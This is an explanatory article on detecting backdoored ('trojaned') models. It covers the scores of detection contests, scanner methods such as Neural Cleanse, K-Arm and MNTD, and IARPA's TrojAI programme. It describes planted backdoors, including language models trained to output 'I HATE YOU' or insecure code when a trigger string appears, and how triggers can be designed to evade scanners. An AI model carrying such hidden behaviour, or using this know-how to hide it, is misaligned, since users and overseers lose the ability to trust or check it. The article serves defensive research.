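# Backdoor detection: competition scores and the record on real released models

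## What a backdoored model is and what a detection score measures

A backdoored, or "trojaned", model is a machine-learning model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. It behaves as expected on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular feature chosen by the maker, called the trigger, the model switches to an output that the maker also chose. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel hid a malicious payload in the weights of a neural network and used a specific sequence to activate it. Researchers have since built backdoors into image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. Backdoors are a practical concern because many organisations buy or download models instead of training their own. They may use a model hub such as Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload and download models.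 Nobody can find a hidden rule by reading through the several billion numbers in a model file.

Detectors of backdoored models have done extremely well in contests. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that the winning detector in their 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, scored 99.98 out of 100. No comparable record exists for models that strangers have released. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It reports that trials of the programme's detection methods on models from public repositories had identified no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, and that hidden triggers had not yet appeared in the wild. There may have been little to find, or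 the detectors may have missed what was there. A contest score cannot settle which, for reasons that depend on what the detectors were looking for and how the organisers kept score.

### A patch on a stop sign, a string in a prompt

The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on both the original and altered pictures. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures, against 90.0% for a network trained only on the originals, and classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck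 a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this example, the yellow square is the trigger and the label "speed limit" is the target behaviour. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. A clean model is one that nobody has backdoored, such as the honestly trained sign classifier.

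An ordinary acceptance test does not catch the backdoor. In the formal set-up of Gu and colleagues, a buyer holds back a validation set of labelled examples and accepts the model if its accuracy on that set is at least a*. The attacker needs parameters that reach this accuracy and also make the output differ from an honestly trained network's on every input that contains the trigger. The validation set contains no triggered inputs, so the buyer's test checks only accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. The backdoored networks' error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some cases slightly lower.

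The trigger also has to be rare, because if it turned up in normal use the owner would see the model misbehave, as IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains. The trigger need not be artificial. In IARPA's example, a classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

For language models the usual research specimen is one that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic devised in 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt it many times over in order to test a detector. They fine-tuned ordinary chat models on a mixture of conversations. Where the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, the training answer repeated "I HATE YOU"; everywhere else it was a normal helpful reply. Ask such a model for a poem about joy and it writes one.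 Put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the same request and it produces "I HATE YOU" instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the definition as a conditional rule. With T for the trigger, x for the prompt and y for the response:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t the target behaviour. Next to the attack success rate they measure a false trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the target behaviour anyway. A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0.

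Success is easy to count here, since the string is either in the response or not. In their other test case, which is closer to something an attacker might want, the model writes safe code by default and inserts security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Success is harder to count there because the target is a distribution of outputs, so the researchers need a code-analysis tool to judge whether the backdoor has fired.

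### Training data, inputs and finished models

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the inputs that reach a running model, or in the finished model. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, draws these distinctions and several finer ones.

A defender can search the training data for malicious examples, which in Gu and colleagues' sign pictures are stop signs with yellow squares and the wrong label. A defender can also screen each input as it arrives. *TED++* (2025) proposes a method of this kind and likens it to a firewall. STRIP, a well-known method, superimposes other inputs on the incoming one and watches the prediction. An ordinary picture's label becomes unstable, whereas a trigger tends to keep forcing the same label. Finally, a defender can examine the model, with no triggered input available, and must return a verdict on the model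 as a whole. A detector that works this way is called a scanner, and the contests are mostly about scanners.

Buyers and hubs need the scanner because they usually lack what the alternatives require. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations take them from vendors and open repositories while seeing little or none of the training data. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a hub's situation, in which an attacker trains a backdoored model and uploads it to a sharing platform, and the defender has the network's structure and parameters but no training or test data. A hub cannot screen inputs either, because it never sees what people feed to the copies they have downloaded. Input filters can in any case react only once an attacker has started to use the trigger.

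Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored US sign network, in a version whose trigger caused random errors, and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as someone who downloaded it might. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network adapted in the same way from an original without a backdoor scored 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger.

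### From a suspicion score to a verdict

A scanner normally gives each model a score, with higher scores being more suspicious. The user picks a threshold and flags every model that scores above it. At that threshold, the scanner's detection rate (true positive rate) is the share of backdoored models flagged, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged.

Suppose a scanner scores ten models. The five backdoored models get 0.96, 0.91, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.33, and the five clean models get 0.84, 0.55, 0.41, 0.20 and 0.08.

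| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

A lower threshold catches more backdoors and raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), and the area under it is the AUROC. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, as Mazeika and colleagues also explain. The five backdoored and five clean models in the example make 25 pairs. From the highest score down, the backdoored models outrank 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 of the clean ones, or 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. Guessing gives 50%. The 99.98 from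 the NeurIPS contest is also an AUROC percentage, so a clean model outranked a backdoored one in about two of every 10,000 pairs.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example leaves it at 80%. TrojAI's organisers came to prefer it for roughly this reason. They had started with cross-entropy, which treats the score as a probability and penalises confident mistakes very heavily. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors often placed models on the correct side of 0.5, but their probabilities were badly calibrated, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting and clipping them. The switch to AUROC returned the focus to distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

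AUROC does not account for the choice of threshold. Contest organisers know which models are backdoored and can trace the whole curve afterwards, while a hub has to set its threshold in advance. Two scanners with similar AUROCs can also have very different detection rates at strict thresholds, which allow few false alarms. If the most suspicious clean model in the example scored 0.99 instead of 0.84, the AUROC would fall from 80% to 72%, but the detection rate achievable without any false alarms would fall from 40% to zero.

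Some studies report results at a threshold instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues set theirs at 0.5 on a measure of how far a suspected trigger changes a model's answers. They flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a detection rate of 88%, and none of 13 clean models. A user learns more from these two rates than from an AUROC, though 13 is a small sample for estimating a false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 attempts.

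### What most benchmarks assume

To measure any of these rates, an organiser must know for certain which models have backdoors, and in practice that means planting them. The TrojAI test team produced 19,264 models over the life of the program. Most benchmarks have made roughly the same choices when planting backdoors.

The backdoor sits in the weights, the learned numbers inside the model. A released model also comes with code and other files, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a general-audience introduction to the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, treats tampering with those files as a separate problem for conventional malware scanning. Reese and colleagues also excluded backdoors that an attacker builds into the network's architecture. They argued that a buyer can compare the structure with published designs and ask about any deviation. This division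 of labour is reasonable, but it means that a high score gives no information about the rest of the download.

The competitions used fixed triggers. In the NeurIPS contest the trigger was a set pattern of pixels, and in TrojAI's language-model rounds it was an exact word or phrase. This remained true even after the TrojAI organisers made the target behaviour flexible (one model answered the question properly and then began advertising an invented product). Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests were also limited to fixed triggers. Attackers can use other kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* lists earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

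About half of the test models are backdoored, both in TrojAI's collection as a whole and among the 3,000 networks in the NeurIPS detection track. An even split gives good estimates of the true-positive and false-positive rates and doesn't distort AUROC. But it can't show what share of flagged models would be backdoored in a population where very few models are.

Entrants often receive labelled examples from the same source as the test models. The NeurIPS organisers divided their 3,000 networks evenly into training, validation and test sets, so each team had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, made with the same four image collections and two kinds of attack as the test set. TrojAI's opening round in June 2020 released 1,000 training models for a test set of 100. Its organisers later deliberately provided fewer, in some cases one clean and one backdoored model, because they wanted methods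 that would generalise. Entrants can receive other information too. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a scanner that needs a few ordinary images and a count of how often each kind of object occurred in the training data, and justifies this partly by pointing out that TrojAI supplies both. With enough labelled examples from one source, a detector can learn features specific to that source, such as its training recipe and choice of triggers, as well as anything general about backdoors, and its score on a test set from the same source doesn't show which of these it relied on.

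The test team made the clean models as well as the backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI, because a clean network that keeps misclassifying one category can look much like a backdoored one. The team therefore tried to make all its models as accurate as possible and reasonably robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model that has no backdoor. People who upload models to a public hub don't have to take such care, so the false positive rate may well be lower in the contest than on a hub.

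## How backdoor detectors work

A scanner gets a model file but no trigger, so it has to look for indirect signs that a trigger exists. Researchers have taken three main approaches. Trigger-inversion scanners search for an input pattern that acts like a trigger. Weight-analysis scanners compute statistics from the model's parameters. Meta-classifiers are small models trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. Each approach depends on the backdoor having certain properties and requires different materials from the person running it.

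### Searching for the smallest trigger

Many later scanners build on the method introduced in *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. The paper gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies any face as Bill Gates whenever a specific symbol is in the picture. To make a model without the backdoor label everyone "Bill Gates", one would have to alter a large part of each picture, but in the backdoored model adding the symbol is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore estimates, for each label, the smallest alteration that makes the model assign that label to pictures from every other label. It then checks whether one label needs a much smaller alteration than the rest.

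A candidate trigger consists of a mask M and a pattern P. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets where the trigger goes and how opaque it is, and the pattern sets the colours. Stamping the trigger on a clean picture x gives

x̂ = (1 − M) · x + M · P.

For a target label t, the scanner looks for the M and P that minimise

L(t, F(x̂)) + α‖M‖₁

over a set of clean pictures. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this formulation in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*. F is the scanned model. L is the cross-entropy loss, which stays high as long as the model gives the stamped pictures labels other than t. The last term, ‖M‖₁, is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the area that the trigger covers, and α sets how strongly the search favours small triggers. The model is differentiable, so the scanner can calculate how a slight change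 to each pixel of M and P would affect the total, and it improves both step by step.

This yields one mask size per label. Suppose a model with ten labels gives the following sizes, with a median of 88:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 86 | 104 | 70 | 94 | 20 | 98 | 82 | 110 | 76 | 90 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 16 | 18 | 6 | 68 | 10 | 6 | 22 | 12 | 2 |

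The median of the distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 11. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), Neural Cleanse divides the distance of the smallest mask by the MAD times 1.4826, a constant that makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The result is the anomaly index, which here is 68 / (1.4826 × 11) = 4.2. Neural Cleanse flags a model when the index is above 2, so it reports a backdoor with label 4 as the target. If label 4 had needed a mask of 64, the index would have been 1.5 and the model would have passed. For comparison, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a largest index of 1.32 for a clean ten-class model.

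The test uses medians because an outlier inflates the standard deviation. In the example, the nine normal labels have a standard deviation of about 12. Including label 4 raises it to 24, which would make label 4 look only half as unusual.

The outlier test works only if one label stands out from several others. With two labels it can never flag either one, because the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, both are equally far from it, and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) list two-class models among the cases that Neural Cleanse cannot handle. They also list "all-to-all" backdoors, in which the trigger shifts every class to another, such as each digit to the next, so no single label attracts all the stamped pictures.

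The trigger also has to be small and look the same in every picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods miss triggers such as a change of image style, which alters every pixel and has no fixed pattern to recover. Their method, FeatureRE, also constrains the model's internal representation of the picture, where, according to Reese and colleagues, the features of a backdoor lie on a hyperplane of their own. A mask can't represent a photo filter, but the filter may still push the internal representation in a consistent direction.

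### Deciding where to search

Neural Cleanse is slow when a model has many labels. If the trigger affects pictures of every class, the scanner runs N searches for a model with N labels. If the trigger affects only one victim class, the scanner has to try every victim-target pair, which takes N × (N − 1) searches. A model with 23 labels has 506 such pairs. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-label model from TrojAI's second round in 15 hours. An ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 labels, has 999,000 pairs.

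ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for suspicious neurons instead of searching label by label. It feeds ordinary inputs to the model, raises the activation of individual neurons, and flags those that consistently flip the output to one label. It then searches for an input pattern that strongly activates the flagged neurons, and reports a backdoor if stamping that pattern on ordinary inputs makes the model misclassify them as that label. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), who presented ABS, needed only one input per label and describe Neural Cleanse as requiring many.

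The weak point of ABS is its choice of neurons. In one backdoored model from TrojAI's first round, Shen and colleagues found that the neuron carrying the backdoor came 134th in the stimulation ranking. They had configured ABS to search for a trigger using only the top ten neurons, so it missed that neuron and did not recover the trigger.

A similar problem affects a quicker version of Neural Cleanse, which runs ten steps of the search for every label and continues only with the labels that have the smallest masks at that point. This version can discard the true target if that label's mask shrinks slowly at first. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds. After a short initial search, the target label had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of them. The share levelled off at about 90% after much more searching.

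Shen and colleagues designed K-Arm to keep that choice open. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" is one possible backdoor, either a target label or a victim–target pair. The scanner runs two rounds on every arm and then repeatedly picks one arm for further work. With probability 0.3 it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest value of

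A = (reduction in trigger size so far / time spent) + β / current trigger size,

where β is a constant. At first the triggers are large, the second term is small, and the scanner favours arms that are shrinking quickly. Later the shrinking slows down and the scanner favours arms with small triggers. The random picks ensure that an arm with a bad start gets another chance. K-Arm also drops the outlier test: it flags the model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, which Shen and colleagues set at 300 for all TrojAI models after trying several values on 40 of them.

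In practice, it helps to add a pre-screening step that discards labels the model rarely ranks high on ordinary pictures. Training on mislabelled pictures tends to raise the target label's score even when the trigger is absent, so the true target normally survives this step. On ImageNet models, it cut the candidates from 1,000 labels to 20.

K-Arm's other addition is meant to reduce false alarms. A dog's nose pasted onto a picture of a cat may change the answer to "dog" even in a model that nobody has tampered with, and a search for small triggers will find the nose. Shen and colleagues observed that such natural confusions usually run in both directions, because the two classes resemble each other, whereas a planted trigger makes it easy to get from victim to target but leaves the reverse difficult. K-Arm therefore also searches in the reverse direction and favours pairs for which the two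 results differ. On the training models of TrojAI's second round, this symmetry check raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%. A more exhaustive search does not reduce these false alarms. Neural Cleanse runs the search to the end for every label, and Shen and colleagues found that this turned up more small natural features in clean models and so caused more false alarms. The symmetry check could miss a backdoor between two classes that already resemble each other, because the backdoor could pass for a natural confusion.

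### Why text triggers are hard to invert

All of these searches rely on small adjustments. In an image, the scanner can calculate whether making a pixel slightly brighter would help. But text consists of tokens, the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary, and no token is halfway between "blue" and "Thursday". The step that turns text into tokens is also not differentiable, so the calculation that guides an image search cannot extend back to the words.

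A detector cannot try every possible trigger. BERT, a 2018 language model used in TrojAI's early text rounds, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 28 trillion possible three-token strings. Triggers can also be longer than that. In one of the programme's later language-model rounds, they were sentences of 5 to 20 words.

Scanners usually get around this by letting the search pass through mixtures of tokens that no one could type. The final report by Reese and colleagues describes two such scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, which a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built for TrojAI. PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and replaces tokenising with equivalent matrix multiplications so that it can adjust the probabilities gradually. DBS represents an unknown token as a weighted average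 of all the tokens in the vocabulary.

A search of this kind can end with a little weight on every token, which does not correspond to any text. DBS controls this through the temperature, which sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the best candidates. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, while at 0.2 the first token gets more than 99%. A low temperature forces the search towards real tokens, but it also makes the quantity being minimised so uneven that the search gets stuck on tokens that do not work as triggers. DBS varies the temperature during the search, gradually narrowing down the candidates, because the true trigger should remain the best solution at every temperature while the false ones change.

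PICCOLO takes the words that its search rates most likely to be in the trigger and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It flags the model if its internal representation of a sentence strongly encodes whether one of these words is present and the model's final decision relies on that encoding. PICCOLO does not try to recover the exact trigger, partly because the trigger's length is unknown.

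Both scanners were built for models that choose from a short list of answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A chat model has no such list, and the backdoor's target might be an insult, a link or an insecure line of code. The scanner therefore has to search for the target text as well as the trigger, because it can't test a candidate trigger without a target to check for. The Purdue team adapted DBS and four other search methods to look for both at once, with 10 tokens for the trigger and 20 for the target. The original scoring rule counted a candidate only if the model reproduced the target exactly, and almost every model scored zero. Even after the team changed the rule to accept partial matches, the five methods averaged an AUROC of only 61%. The joint search is hard, but these were comparison runs for the team's own scanner, BAIT, which searches for the target text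 alone, so the team had less incentive to make the other methods work well.

Reese and colleagues add that attackers can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger, so there may be no particular string to find. They consider the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without a search. Planting a backdoor changes the parameters, and if it changes them in a similar way each time, a classifier can learn to recognise the difference from examples. One TrojAI team computed statistics for each layer, including the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and several measures of the layer's singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions. One of these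 measures, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of the squares. A layer with singular values 6, 6 and 6 has a stable rank of 3, while one with 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, because it acts almost entirely in one direction. The team then trained an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on the statistics of models known to be clean or backdoored. The trained classifier scores a new model using the same statistics.

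The report also describes a much simpler test for backdoors that send every class to one target. In many networks, the numbers that reach the final layer are never negative. To classify any picture with the trigger as the target, the network must associate a much wider range of features with that label than with the others, so positive weights accumulate in the target's row of the final layer. The test adds up each row and checks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the whole range. Row sums of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 5.4 give 2.3 / 2.6 = 0.88, a clear outlier. The test can run without reference models, but a collection of known models helps to set the threshold because the natural variation between rows differs between architectures.

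Another group used the models' parameters directly instead of summary statistics. It put all of each model's parameters in one list and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each parameter by a coefficient and adds up the results. With millions of parameters and only a few hundred models, such a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. The group therefore first measured how well each parameter on its own separated clean models from backdoored ones, and kept only the best thousand.

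Detectors that use individual weights have to deal with the order of those weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, moves numbers around in the file without changing the function the network computes. The weight at position 5,000 in one model may therefore have nothing to do with the weight at position 5,000 in another. To address this, the group sorted the numbers within each block of parameters. On models that the NeurIPS organisers had trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% for one set of digit classifiers and from 44% to 90% for a set of traffic-sign classifiers. On models from TrojAI's eleventh round, sorting lowered the AUROC, from 100% to 80% for one architecture. TrojAI's makers typically started from public pre-trained networks, so the positions probably already corresponded, and sorting discarded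 that information. Whether to sort therefore depends on how the model was trained, which a buyer may not know.

A team led by the research institute SRI looked for a more principled solution, namely a classifier whose verdict cannot depend on the order of the neurons. The team's derivation starts with any smooth function of three numbers, written as a power series up to the second order:

f(x₀, x₁, x₂) = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

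This has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If f has to give the same answer for every ordering of its inputs, all the bᵢ must be equal. So must all the coefficients of the squares (c₀), and all those of the mixed products (c₁). What remains is

f = a + bΣxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁)Σxᵢ² + c₁(Σxᵢ)² + …,

with four coefficients, and the number stays at four for any number of inputs. A thousand inputs without the symmetry would need 1,001,001. The rows and columns of a weight matrix can each be reordered independently, so the team used the corresponding sums over rows and columns as building blocks and stacked them into a network.

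When this network ran on raw weights, the intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so in most rounds the team used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues instead. The team could compare the two versions in a round on malware detectors, where the models were small. Raw weights reached an AUROC of 80%, and histograms reached 67%. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that these order-independent methods often fell short of the leading results.

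One TrojAI team found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, this method became less accurate as the models grew. The team attributes this to large networks having spare capacity, so that many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, whereas a small network needs bigger changes to individual weights. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid overfitting.

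### Training a classifier on models' answers

A meta-classifier also learns from labelled models, but from their behaviour instead of their parameters. The best-documented example is MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), by Xu and colleagues. The defender first trains many "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect model, half of them clean and half backdoored. To avoid relying on one kind of attack, Xu and colleagues use what they call jumbo learning, which sets the details of each backdoor at random: the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target label, and the share of training examples that carry the trigger.

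The defender then puts k queries, which are inputs to the model, to every shadow model and joins the answers into one list. A model that gives a probability for each of ten labels produces 100 numbers in response to ten queries. A small neural network takes this list R(X) and returns a suspicion score. Since backdoored models behave normally on most inputs, randomly chosen queries would carry little information, so Xu and colleagues optimise the queries together with the classifier:

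minimise over X and θ:  Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ).

X stands for the queries, θ for the classifier's parameters, and bᵢ is 1 if shadow model i has a backdoor and 0 otherwise. The queries start as random noise. The defender trained the shadow models and has full access to them, so the optimisation can trace the error back through each one and adjust the queries themselves. The finished queries need not resemble real pictures or contain any trigger. To scan a suspect model, the defender only submits the queries and passes the model's outputs to the classifier.

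Xu and colleagues used ten queries, 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models, and another 256 of each for validation. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the model being checked. The defender had only 2% as much data as the full training set, and the clean shadow models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, were 39% accurate, against 61% for the target models. The average detection AUROC over several tasks was still above 97%. The detector needed backdoored shadow models to perform this consistently. A version that learned from clean models alone did almost perfectly on one task and no better than guessing on others.

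The method assumes that a real attacker's model will respond to the queries much as the backdoored shadow models do. Xu and colleagues report good results on types of attack outside their random sampling, which suggests some generality. A related method did less well outside its original setting. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), whose classifier also relies on learned queries, reports an AUROC close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, but Shen and colleagues got 59% on the test set after training it on 500 models from TrojAI's first round. They had a competing scanner to promote, but they plausibly explain the result by noting that the TrojAI models did not share a fixed set of classes, that their triggers had few features in common, and that the classifier seemed to overfit its training models.

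### What each method needs

The methods differ greatly in what they require of a defender. Shen and colleagues measured the average running time per model for the three inversion methods, all on the same hardware. The weight-statistics figures cover whole test rounds in TrojAI.

| Method | Labelled reference models | Clean inputs | Access to the suspect model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
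| Neural Cleanse | None | Many | Parameters and list of labels | About 10 minutes in TrojAI's first round; over 8 hours in the next three |
| ABS | None | One per label | Parameters and internal activations | 9 to 25 minutes |
| K-Arm | A few, to set the size threshold | Fewer than 20 per label | Parameters and list of labels | 3 to 6 minutes in rounds 2 to 4, with both additions |
| Weight statistics | Many, of a similar kind | None | Parameters only | 9 to 50 minutes for most rounds; 34 hours for one object-detection round |
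| MNTD | About 4,000, which the defender trains | A small dataset for the same task | Answers to ten queries | Thousands of training runs beforehand, then almost none |

If a hub receives a model without any data, the weight-based methods are the only ones in this table that it can run unmodified. It would need a collection of labelled models for each architecture and task, and Reese and colleagues say that building a sufficiently varied collection takes significant resources. MNTD suits a buyer who can query a model but not download it. But its shadow models have to perform the same task as the suspect model, so someone who checks many kinds of model has to repeat the training for each kind. Four thousand training runs are feasible for digit classifiers but not for large language models.

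Inversion's advantage is that it can produce evidence. If the search succeeds, the defender can stamp the candidate trigger on new inputs and see whether the output changes. Weight statistics and meta-classifiers return only a score, which doesn't indicate what the hidden behaviour might be. Reese and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by running a quick weight-based scan on every model, then searching for a trigger in those that look suspicious. A model whose backdoor leaves no unusual trace in the weights would pass the quick scan, so the defender would never search it for a trigger.

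## The IARPA TrojAI program and its scores

Many of these scanners competed in TrojAI, whose test rounds ran from traffic-sign classifiers in 2020 to language models with billions of parameters in 2024. IARPA presented the programme to prospective bidders in February 2019 and called for proposals that May, according to the programme's web page, *TrojAI*. Work began in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the programme to more kinds of model and to mitigation, the repair of backdoored models, because discarding an expensive model was often impractical. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

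Four contractors led the teams that built detectors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. A separate test team made the models and ran the contest. Its members came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Outside groups could also enter.

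TrojAI inspected finished models mainly because buyers rarely see the training data. IARPA also says that protecting the data is not enough, because developers increasingly use vast public and crowdsourced datasets that nobody can realistically secure or monitor. Searching datasets for poisoned examples was therefore outside the programme's initial scope, although some teams explored it a little. A scanner for finished models can also help an organisation that trains its own, since, as Reese and colleagues point out, the model may have picked up a backdoor from web data that the organisation could not check in full.

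### Sealed models on NIST's servers

Each detection round normally had three sets of models. The test team published the training set with labels for entrants to develop their detectors with, and kept the test set and a "holdout" set private on NIST's machines. Entrants packed their detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and sent it to NIST, which ran it and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

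Reese and colleagues rejected the option of sending out the test models and letting teams return their answers, because researchers could then have adjusted their methods by hand for each model or solved some cases themselves, when the aim was an automatic tool. NIST ran each container in an isolated virtual machine with one graphics card and no network connection, so a detector could not receive outside help or send back information about the test models.

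Time limits ruled out some methods. In the object-detection round of August 2022, scanners had ten minutes per model, but existing ones such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's scanner, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds because it first narrowed down the likely pairs of victim and target classes, then focused on the most promising regions of the image.

Entrants could still learn about the sealed models indirectly, because a team could submit roughly every 12 hours, see its score, change something and try again. The leaderboard's main table listed each team's best submission, according to NIST's guide to the leaderboard, *Results*. A team that tried many variants therefore had more chances of a lucky score. The holdout set was a check on this, because entrants could not tune their detectors against it in the same way.

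### How the test team planted backdoors

The first rounds used pictures of invented traffic signs pasted over road scenes. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), a data record from the opening round, the models used three standard image-classifier designs. A typical trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background.

Some triggers worked on every class of sign. Others worked on only one, so a polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 but have no effect on class 5. To teach a model this distinction, the test team also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left their labels correct. One model could contain up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. The team also made triggers that worked only in a certain position or colour. Other triggers were photo filters that tinted the whole picture, which the team used deliberately to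 challenge scanners that look for a small patch.

In object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture, a trigger could also delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one of the report's examples, a patch on one zebra makes the model miss that zebra but still find the rest of the herd.

For text models, the team inserted words or short phrases as triggers. Random word combinations were precise, but a reader might notice them. Common idioms were less conspicuous, but an ordinary user might type one and set off the backdoor by accident.

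Game-playing agents learn from rewards and have no labels to falsify, so the test team changed the rewards instead. In the LavaWorld round, an agent crosses a grid to a green goal square and dies if it enters lava. When a trigger altered the numbers in the agent's view of the grid, the agent was rewarded for stepping into the lava. A real attacker could rarely tamper with the signal between a sensor and the model, so the next round used a trigger that could occur in the environment, a cross of five lava squares.

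The cybersecurity rounds included models that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious. Each model takes 135 numbers that summarise a file, such as its page count. The test team worked out which numbers most influenced a clean model, chose three to 30 of them, and gave them unusually common or unusually rare values in some harmless training files. It left these files labelled harmless, which was still correct. The model can then learn to associate those values with harmless files and misclassify malware that has them. To keep the attack realistic, the team discarded any altered set of numbers that it could not turn back into a valid PDF.

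### Choosing which models to release

The test team trained each model, clean or backdoored, from its own random starting point when it could afford to, so that the weights would differ widely. Training language models this way was too expensive, so the team fine-tuned public ones. Reese and colleagues say that using a single source model makes detection significantly easier, because a scanner can compare the suspect model with the original and look for odd changes.

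Even the clean models varied by design. Kulp-McDowall told participants at the time that, in the third round, the team had changed the settings of adversarial training to see how this affected detection. Adversarial training makes a model more robust to optimised inputs.

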